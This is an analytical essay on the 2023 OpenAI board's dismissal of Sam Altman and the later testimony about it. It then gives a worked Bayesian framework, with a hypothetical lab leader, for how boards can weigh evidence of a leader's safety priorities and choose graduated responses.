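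On Sunday night, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft then hired Altman and Brockman and offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had wanted to protect his company's investment. Employees could now threaten to leave without much fear of unemployment, and more than 750 signed a letter saying they might resign and join Microsoft.

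Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. According to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023), he said on Monday that he deeply regretted his role, and he threatened to quit unless the board resigned. But he did not withdraw his allegations. He later testified that he had changed sides, a move he called "a Hail Mary," because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

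Employees also had a financial reason to sign. They expected to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year, and the crisis put the sale at risk. An employee who thought Altman dishonest might still have signed to protect the sale. Many employees probably did trust him, but they had not seen the memos. The letter was therefore poor evidence of Altman's character, though it clearly showed how much power the staff had.

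The two sides reached a deal on November 21. Altman testified that he had insisted on a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me," as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

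### The review that nobody outside could read

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to review the dismissal and chose the law firm WilmerHale, according to OpenAI (2023). The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024, OpenAI published a short summary of the findings, but not the full report, and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

According to the summary, WilmerHale reached these conclusions:

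- A breakdown in trust between Altman and the earlier board led to the dismissal.
- The board's announcement of November 17 accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- Worries about product safety, the speed of OpenAI's work or its finances did not cause the dismissal.
- The board acted hurriedly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.
- The directors were entitled to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal."

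Taylor also told reporters that the earlier board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

The summary leaves out whether Altman misled the directors. An announcement can accurately describe a board's reasons even if the board is wrong about the facts. The last finding is also only a limited endorsement of Altman, because a board can sensibly dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct does not require it.

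Two of the directors' complaints concerned what Altman had said about safety reviews. In its finding about safety, WilmerHale may have meant that the directors objected to his statements but did not think any product was dangerous. That is consistent with the testimony, but a reader of the summary could wrongly conclude that the complaints had nothing to do with safety.

Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so they had some interest in finding it sound. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Releasing the report would have let outsiders judge. OpenAI had legitimate reasons to protect witnesses and legal advice, but it could have removed names and published a finding on each main allegation.

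### What the witnesses said under oath

The 2026 trial put much of the evidence on the public record. Nearly every witness had something to gain or protect.

| Witness | Testimony | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | He stood by having written that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" | He now runs a rival lab, but also owns a stake in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his lawyers |
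| Murati | Altman told different people opposite things and sometimes deceived her | She now runs a rival startup |
| Toner | She described "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candor and resistance to oversight | She was defending her own decision |
| McCauley | The directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" | She was also defending her decision |
| Altman | He denied trying to deceive the board and blamed misunderstandings | His job and reputation were at stake |
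| Taylor | Altman has "been forthright with me and the other board members" | He leads the board that kept Altman, and was not a director before the dismissal |

The quotations from Toner come from Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026), Altman's denial from ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and Taylor's statement from *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

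Taylor's testimony does not contradict the former directors', because he was describing a later period. Altman may have become more careful after losing his job, or may deal more openly with directors he trusts. Taylor can say whether anything Altman has told him since November 2023 turned out to be false, but he has no first-hand knowledge of what Altman told Toner in 2022.

Murati is a particularly useful witness because she criticized Altman and still wanted him to stay. Someone exaggerating to justify his removal would have been unlikely to say she wanted him to stay. But according to *Openai musk v altman mira murati*, she also said that her criticism was "completely management related," which makes her testimony weaker evidence that Altman neglected safety.

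The four critical witnesses were not fully independent, because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati and the directors relied on both. Their agreement on GPT-4 Turbo therefore adds little to Murati's word and screenshots. Their agreement is stronger evidence when each describes a separate episode from memory, as McCauley did when she denied having wanted Toner to leave.

Two other witnesses spoke more directly about safety. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the company had become more focused on products, and that she left after it decided to dissolve her team in 2024. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid at least $300,000, said that a nonprofit board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and lied about whether it needed one. In giving this opinion, he assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove both.

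The trial did not settle whether they could, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide the merits. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Neither Altman nor the former directors can fairly say that the court vindicated them. Even a ruling on the merits would have been about OpenAI's obligations as a charity, and might not have addressed whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

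### The New Yorker's investigation

In April 2026, three weeks before the trial began, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They spoke to more than 100 people, interviewed Altman repeatedly, and obtained the memos. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they said they had found no single piece of decisive evidence, but they described many smaller episodes that had convinced people around Altman that they could not rely on what he said. Some were trivial boasts, while others concerned his financial interests or what he had told directors and executives about safety testing.

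The investigation also drew on memos by Dario Amodei, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei left OpenAI almost three years before the dismissal, so what he saw there could not have come from Murati's screenshots. His memos are therefore partly independent evidence of a pattern, though he had quarreled with Altman and now leads OpenAI's main rival.

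Farrow and Marantz also looked into damaging rumors about Altman's private life, which many people in the industry repeated as common knowledge. They found no evidence for the rumors and learned that Altman's rivals were spreading them. A director should therefore count the people who describe a specific false statement they heard Altman make, not everyone who calls him a liar.

Farrow described Altman as someone who senses what other people want and tells them that he wants it too, rather than as a calculating villain. Altman himself spoke of being a people pleaser. If that is right, his statements about safety are even less informative than most leaders' because they depend on the audience. They need not be conscious lies, since he may partly believe each version as he says it.

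### How the directors handled each stage

The directors gathered evidence fairly well. They noticed gaps in what Altman told them and asked for screenshots, and Toner compared a statement with the record. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) suggests that the memo was not written on impulse. But too much of the material came from one executive, and the directors had no regular record of what safety staff had recommended and what Altman had decided. Such a record would have revealed more about his priorities than dozens of pages about quarrels between executives.

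The directors tested the evidence badly. Sutskever suggested in the memo that they might talk to people such as Bob McGrew, a senior research executive, but he did not know whether they had. He knew of no effort to question several others he had named. Kwon could probably have settled what the lawyers thought about GPT-4 Turbo in ten minutes, and the safety panel's records would have shown whether it reviewed the model. Even a partial check would have helped. If five of a memo's 20 claims are wrong, checking five claims at random has an 81% chance of finding at least one error.

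The directors' best excuse for not checking was the need for secrecy. They had no votes to spare, and Altman had already discussed removing one of them. If he had learned of the plan, he might have won over Sutskever or D'Angelo before the vote. But the directors could have routinely requested the panel's records or had a lawyer interview former employees. After the vote, they could have put Altman on leave for a few weeks while an outside firm questioned everyone, including him. The staff might have revolted anyway, but a temporary measure would have given them less reason to.

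The directors' explanation of their decision was weaker than their evidence. They may have feared a defamation suit, and they wanted to protect Murati. But their evidence about the startup fund and the GPT-4 approvals did not depend on her, and they could have described both in four sentences. Because the directors gave no examples, Altman could tell investors that the board had dismissed him over something vague, and many believed him.

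The board acted within its legal powers but had not prepared for the consequences. It had no interim leader committed to the decision, no agreement with Microsoft, and no plan for the employees' share sale. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

### Were the directors right?

The case for the directors starts with the nonprofit board's duty to make sure that a potentially dangerous technology benefited humanity. The board depended on the chief executive for most of its information, and directors who cannot trust that information cannot do their job, whether the cause is deceit, carelessness or a wish to please. They can act on less proof than a criminal court requires. Each director had separate reasons for doubt, and two senior executives who worked with Altman every day had confirmed the pattern. Waiting was also risky, because if Toner had lost her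 seat, the board might never again have had the votes to remove him.

Later events gave the directors' doubts some support. In 2024 it emerged that Altman had signed documents threatening departing employees' shares, a threat he said he had not known about. The directors could not have known this in 2023, so it does not make the dismissal wise, but it is the kind of event you would expect if they were right about him.

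The case against the directors is that they made an almost irreversible decision on evidence they had barely checked, without hearing from Altman. Their main source thought he should stay. Much of the memo described bad management, for which they had milder remedies, such as an independent chairman, a written warning, or a rule that safety staff report directly to the board. They had not shown that Altman put launches ahead of safety. They also misjudged the consequences for the mission. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built the same technology at a company that no nonprofit controlled. Instead, Altman returned, and the three directors who had pressed hardest for his removal lost their seats.

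On balance, the directors had good reason to stop relying on Altman's word and to begin a formal inquiry immediately. They did not have enough tested evidence to dismiss him that week, and they knew very little about what he would give up for safety. Such an inquiry might well have justified dismissing him a month later.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
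| The directors relied on hearsay and mostly on one executive's material | Evidence | Questioning the people named in the memo, starting with Kwon |
| Altman had no chance to reply | Evidence | A written list of allegations and a few days to answer them |
| They had little evidence about his safety priorities | Evidence | A running record of safety advice and launch decisions |
| They gave staff no examples | Preparation | A short statement of checked facts that did not expose Murati |
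| The interim chief executive wanted Altman back | Preparation | Securing a successor's agreement before the vote |
| The share sale turned employees against the decision | Preparation and power | Asking the buyers to commit to the sale, or waiting until it closed |
| Microsoft offered to hire everyone | Power | A contract that barred Microsoft from recruiting OpenAI's staff, if it would have agreed to one |

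Better evidence alone would not have kept Altman out. The employees who forced his return had not read the memo, so they were not reacting to its weaknesses. A more thorough inquiry would have helped only if the directors had been willing to publish its findings and had arranged for someone to run the company while the staff read them.

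## Combining the evidence and deciding what to do

In 2023 OpenAI's directors had several reasons to doubt Altman, but no agreed way to weigh them together or to decide how much doubt would justify each response. A short calculation helps with both. Its inputs are rough, but directors have to state how much weight they give each piece of evidence, and they can then see which disagreements affect the decision.

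### A worked example

Keller, a hypothetical chief executive, runs a lab whose board has spent a year collecting evidence. Before looking at it, the directors think Keller is as likely to be sincere as not, so they start with odds of 1 to 1. They then multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Reason | Odds so far | Chance that Keller is sincere |
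|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 | 50% |
| Keller kept the lab's public promises | 1.5 | Most of them were cheap to keep | 1.5 | 60% |
| Audited figures show a large share of compute for safety | 3 | Few outsiders would have noticed a smaller share | 4.5 | 82% |
| The lab paused training after a public incident | 1.2 | Almost any leader would have paused | 5.4 | 84% |
| Safety staff consistently say that Keller overrules them | 1/4 | Such accounts are four times as likely if Keller is not sincere | 1.35 | 57% |

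To turn odds into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one. Here that is 1.35 ÷ 2.35, or about 57%.

### Evidence that comes from the same place

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if, among sincere leaders and among insincere ones, one item doesn't make another more likely. Suppose the list of kept promises and the compute figure both rest on the same management report. If the report is too flattering, both items are wrong. Counting only the compute figure from this pair gives odds of 3 × 1.2 × 1/4 = 0.9, or a probability of 47%. If the auditor checked the report's arithmetic but never opened the computing logs, a ratio of 3 for the compute figure is also too high.

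People are bad at noticing this kind of overlap. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) gave some participants overlapping information and others independent information. They scored each person from 0 (allowing fully for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it). The median was 0.68 with overlapping information and 0.05 with independent information. Paying people more for accuracy hardly helped, but the median fell to zero in a simpler version of the task. A board can simplify its own task by writing the original source next to every piece of evidence.

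Double counting can also make an honest leader look guilty. If four employees describe the same meeting and the directors count each account separately at 1 to 4, Keller's chance of being sincere falls to 2%. The directors should ask how much the second account would surprise them if they already believed the first. If it would hardly surprise them, the second account's ratio is close to 1.

Public scorecards overlap too. In the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The index draws some of its evidence from the record of safety research at AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, so anyone who uses both is counting some of the same facts twice.

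Grades also vary between scorecards. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's safety framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than frameworks, gave the companies 5% and 20%. A director who already has internal records should probably assign a good public grade a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1.

### How far the answer moves

All these ratios are judgments, because nobody has measured, for example, how many insincere lab leaders had large safety budgets. The directors should therefore change each number and see how the result changes. The table starts from the 47% result.

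| Change | Chance that Keller is sincere |
|---|---|
| Start at 1 to 3, or at 3 to 1, instead of even odds | 23%, or 73% |
| Give the compute figure a ratio of 1.5, or of 5 | 31%, or 60% |
| Give the staff accounts a ratio of 1 to 8, or of 1 to 2 | 31%, or 64% |
| Give the pause a ratio of 1, or of 1.5 | 43%, or 53% |
| Make the first three changes together, all against Keller or all in Keller's favor | 7%, or 90% |

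The board doesn't know whether Keller is sincere, and it would be silly to tell anyone that Keller is "47% sincere." The staff accounts deserve far more of the board's time than the pause does.

Directors should write down their own ratios before they discuss them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* recommends that boards choose the questions in advance, score each one separately on the facts, and only then form an overall verdict. It reports that when companies test professionals in the same job, their evaluations often differ by 50% or more. If three directors give the staff accounts 1 to 2, 1 to 4 and 1 to 8, they should discuss why. Perhaps one of them has read the transcripts and the others haven't.

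The article advises against fixed weights, however, because executives dislike mechanical decisions and because experienced people may notice how the factors interact. But the evidence from hiring favors a formula. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues) pooled 17 studies that compared fixed rules with expert judgment. Combining the information by a fixed rule improved predictions of job performance by more than 50%. The experts were good at gathering information but weighed it differently from one candidate to the next.

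A lab's board would probably gain less from a formula than employers do, because it has nothing like the thousands of later job ratings that employers can check their predictions against. But the board can still apply the same ratios to every executive. Directors who disagree with the calculated figure should say which piece of evidence they would weigh differently, and knowing the executive personally does not count as evidence.

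### How much doubt is enough

A board doesn't have to believe that Keller is probably insincere before it acts. Let p be the probability that Keller is insincere. Let S be the cost of wrongful suspicion, meaning the harm from acting against a sincere leader, and let T be the cost of wrongful trust, meaning the loss from failing to act against an insincere one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 – p) × S, and not acting has an expected cost of p × T. Acting is better when

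p × T > (1 – p) × S, which is the same as p > S / (S + T)

If wrongful trust is nine times as harmful as wrongful suspicion, the threshold for acting is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The chance that Keller is insincere is 43% on the first calculation and 53% on the second, so the board should act in either case. The chance falls below 10% only if all four numbers in the table above change in Keller's favor, and even then it is 8%.

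*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that doctors use the same formula to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but will want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

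Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm twice, which happens when doctors define a disease by the outcome the treatment is meant to prevent. A board would make this mistake if it defined "insincere" as "likely to cause a disaster" and then put the full harm of the disaster into T. Many insincere leaders will never cause a disaster, so T should be an average over all insincere leaders.

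A low threshold for acting is a reason to start with mild steps. If a board acts whenever it sees a 10% chance of insincerity, as many as nine in ten of the leaders it acts against may be sincere. Its first step therefore has to be something a sincere leader can tolerate and the board can undo. Asking for records meets both conditions, and the answers will also change the board's estimate of whether the leader is sincere.

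Directors are likely to set the threshold too high. *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) estimated that boards behave as if replacing a chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million, but that most of this is not a real cost to shareholders. Knowledge at Wharton gives a director's personal relationship with the chief executive as an example of what accounts for the part that isn't real. Directors find it uncomfortable to act against someone they are close to, whether or not the leader turns out to be sincere. If they weigh that discomfort at three times S, their threshold rises from 10% to (1 + 3) / (1 + 9), or 40%, and they will ignore a good deal of evidence that they should act on.

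### Five steps for a board

Each step has different harms and benefits. The figures below are invented, and one unit is the harm done by a needless request for records.

| Step | Harm if Keller is sincere | Loss prevented if Keller is not | Best choice when the chance of insincerity is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for records | 1 | 9 | 10–25% |
| Commission an independent review | 5 | 21 | 25–40% |
| Require board approval of launches | 13 | 33 | 40–60% |
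| Narrow Keller's authority | 25 | 41 | 60–80% |
| Replace Keller | 65 | 51 | Above 80% |

The last column compares each step with the one above it. Moving from a review to board approval of launches adds 8 units of harm if Keller is sincere and prevents 12 more units of loss if not, so it is worthwhile when the probability that Keller is insincere is above 8 / (8 + 12), or 40%. Comparing each step only with doing nothing would be a serious mistake, because replacing Keller would then look justified at 56%, even though requiring board approval of launches would be much better at that probability.

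The board should take over launch approvals whether the chance of insincerity is 43% or 53%, so the directors don't need to settle their argument about the management report first. They should also order the records and the review, because the results could change their estimate considerably. If the review finds that the staff had misunderstood Keller's decisions, their accounts no longer count as evidence of insincerity, and the chance falls to 22%. The board can then give the approvals back. If the review finds written evidence that Keller suppressed test results, and the directors judge that evidence to be six times as likely if Keller is insincere as if Keller is sincere, the chance rises to 87%.

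The value of replacing Keller also depends on the successor. If there is an even chance that the successor has the same priorities, replacement prevents only about 26 units of loss. Narrowing Keller's authority would prevent more loss and do far less harm if Keller is sincere, so replacement would never be the best step. Not every suspicion justifies dismissal, even when humanity's survival is at stake, because dismissal protects nobody if the new leader is similar.

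The board needs to prepare for each step before it takes it.

| Step | Lawyers | Successor | Public explanation | Staff and investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for records | A standing resolution that already names the records | None needed | None needed | Tell the people who keep the records that the request is routine |
| Independent review | A firm that does no work for Keller | Someone who can run the lab if Keller has to go on leave | Two sentences, in case of a leak | Promise witnesses protection from retaliation |
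| Approval of launches | A definition of "launch" and a deadline for the board's answer | A director who can decide quickly, with technical help | The rule applies to whoever holds the job | Give product teams the new timetable, and check whether investors must hear of delays |
| Narrower authority | A check of whether the change lets Keller resign with a payoff | An executive ready to take over the duties | A list of who now decides what | Tell staff and major investors on the same day |
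| Replacement | Advice on the contract, the votes and disclosure | A person who has accepted the job and will defend the decision | A few checked facts that do not expose witnesses | Settle any pending share sale, and have directors ready to answer questions within the hour |

The board information pack covers most of what the records request needs. Replacing the chief executive takes the most preparation, which ordinary boards often haven't done. In surveys by NACD (2024), an association of company directors, 30% of respondents at listed American companies said their board had not identified a successor if the chief executive left tomorrow. At private companies, 36% would be unprepared to identify one.

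Boards are unprepared to replace a chief executive even when they choose the timing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (2022) analyzed 1,399 chief executive departures. When the board had probably forced the departure, it named an interim successor about as often as a permanent one. The permanent successor came from inside the company in only 41% of these cases, compared with 89% when the chief executive left willingly. A lab's board should therefore get to know outside candidates before it needs one. It can truthfully describe this as ordinary planning.

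A board that has lost confidence in a leader's priorities can usually dismiss them without cause and pay severance. Dismissal for cause usually requires proof of something like fraud or a breach of the company's code, and it risks litigation. In August 2024, Starbucks announced that its chief executive was stepping down immediately and that the head of Chipotle would replace him. A filing the next day described the departure as a termination "without cause," according to exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025). Of the 2,705 departures that exechange studied, about a third were forced, but only 44 involved allegations of misconduct.

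American law doesn't make a listed company explain why its chief executive left, and about 31% of the departure announcements gave no reason. Giving no reason would be a poor choice for a lab, as the reaction to OpenAI's vague announcement in 2023 showed.

### What outsiders can do

Outsiders can't take over launch approvals, but they have four other tools, some of which have little downside if the leader turns out to be sincere.

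- **Disclosure demands.** Anyone can ask who may stop a release without the chief executive's consent. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind has that power, and it urged OpenAI to end its leaders' ability to override the company's internal safety group. It also found that the labs' calls for a joint pause did not say what would start it, what would end it or who would decide. A journalist can put these questions to every lab with the same deadline, and publish the refusals.
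- **Contract terms.** A large customer can require notice before a lab weakens its safety framework, prompt warning of incidents, and the right to leave without a penalty. Investors in a private lab can demand information rights. Both have the most leverage before they sign.
- **Votes.** Stockholders can oppose directors who never ask for records. At Anthropic and Meta the founders can outvote them, so this is mainly a protest. It may still have some effect. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, found more forced departures around scandals, activist campaigns and sell-offs by large investors, though the directors may have been reacting to the same bad news as the investors.
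- **Referral to a regulator.** This requires a specific suspected breach. California's attorney general can do nothing with an estimate that a leader is 53% likely to be insincere, but may be able to use a published promise and a document that contradicts it.

A customer often needs less evidence than a director to act on distrust of a lab. If a competitor's model is nearly as good, a customer who wrongly distrusts the lab loses very little by switching.

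### Leaders learn the tests

Keller's compute figure had a ratio of 3, which assumes, for example, that 90% of sincere leaders would spend that much on safety and only 30% of strategic ones would. Once leaders know that directors reward the figure, perhaps 75% of strategic ones will match it. The ratio then falls to 1.2, and the probability that Keller is sincere falls from 47% to 26%, even though Keller hasn't changed. In the signaling inequality, the reward for looking sincere now at least matches the cost.

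Public scores may already depend partly on how well companies produce the documents that graders look for. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes reports on how to carry out safety frameworks. Its members may be more careful than other companies, or just better at producing those documents.

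The public still benefits from the extra safety research, but a strategic leader will stop funding it once the board is no longer checking. Directors can tell executives which subjects they will check without saying which files, weeks or employees they will pick. They should also replace a measure once every lab does well on it.

Openness can make a lab look worse because it exposes more faults. Suppose one lab has 10 serious faults and publishes eight, while another has 30 and outsiders discover three. Anyone who counts reported faults will prefer the second lab, and leaders will learn to publish less. Graders can also make the opposite mistake of treating silence as failure, a risk that the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. A fairer comparison counts only faults that would have come to light at either lab, such as those found by the same outside evaluator with the same access. Refusing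 such access should count against a lab, but only modestly if it has a believable commercial reason.

Luck can also distort a board's judgment. *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015) examined 3,365 CEO changes and found that boards were twice as likely to force a CEO out when their industry was doing very badly as when it was doing very well. A lab's board could similarly blame Keller for an incident that any lab might have had, or excuse a reckless launch because nothing went wrong. It should base its judgment on what Keller knew at the time.

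### When to check again

Even a correct verdict goes out of date. Suppose one sincere leader in ten becomes insincere each year and none becomes sincere again. A leader with a 90% chance of being sincere today would have a 73% chance in two years if the board learned nothing new, and the 27% chance of insincerity would justify an independent review on the scale above. Jenter and Lewellen found that boards rely heavily on recent performance and ignore older results, as if the quality of a chief executive often changes. That habit also makes sense for judging priorities, as long as the recent evidence is good.

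A board should repeat the whole exercise every six months, and sooner after any of these events:

| Event | Why priorities might change | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A stock listing or large share sale | A delay now affects new owners and the leader's own wealth | Launch decisions in the two quarters before and after |
| A change in the competitive lead | A lab that falls behind pays more for waiting, and one that pulls ahead loses the excuse that rivals will overtake it | Whether the leader would repeat an earlier delay at today's cost |
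| A serious incident | Almost any leader behaves well while people are watching | The new safeguards after 30 days, and again after six months |
| A new chief executive, head of safety or controlling owner | The old evidence was about somebody else | Everything, starting from fresh odds |
| A weaker safety framework | The old rule may have been about to cost something | Test results from the month before the change |

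Two of these events recently happened at the best-known labs. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Once it has been public for two full quarters, its directors should compare its launch decisions before and after the listing. They can check its leaders' priorities sooner, in January, when the company decides whether to extend its six-week training delay. OpenAI paused training for a second time in September, so the six-month check on its safeguards falls in March 2027, when fewer people are likely to be watching.
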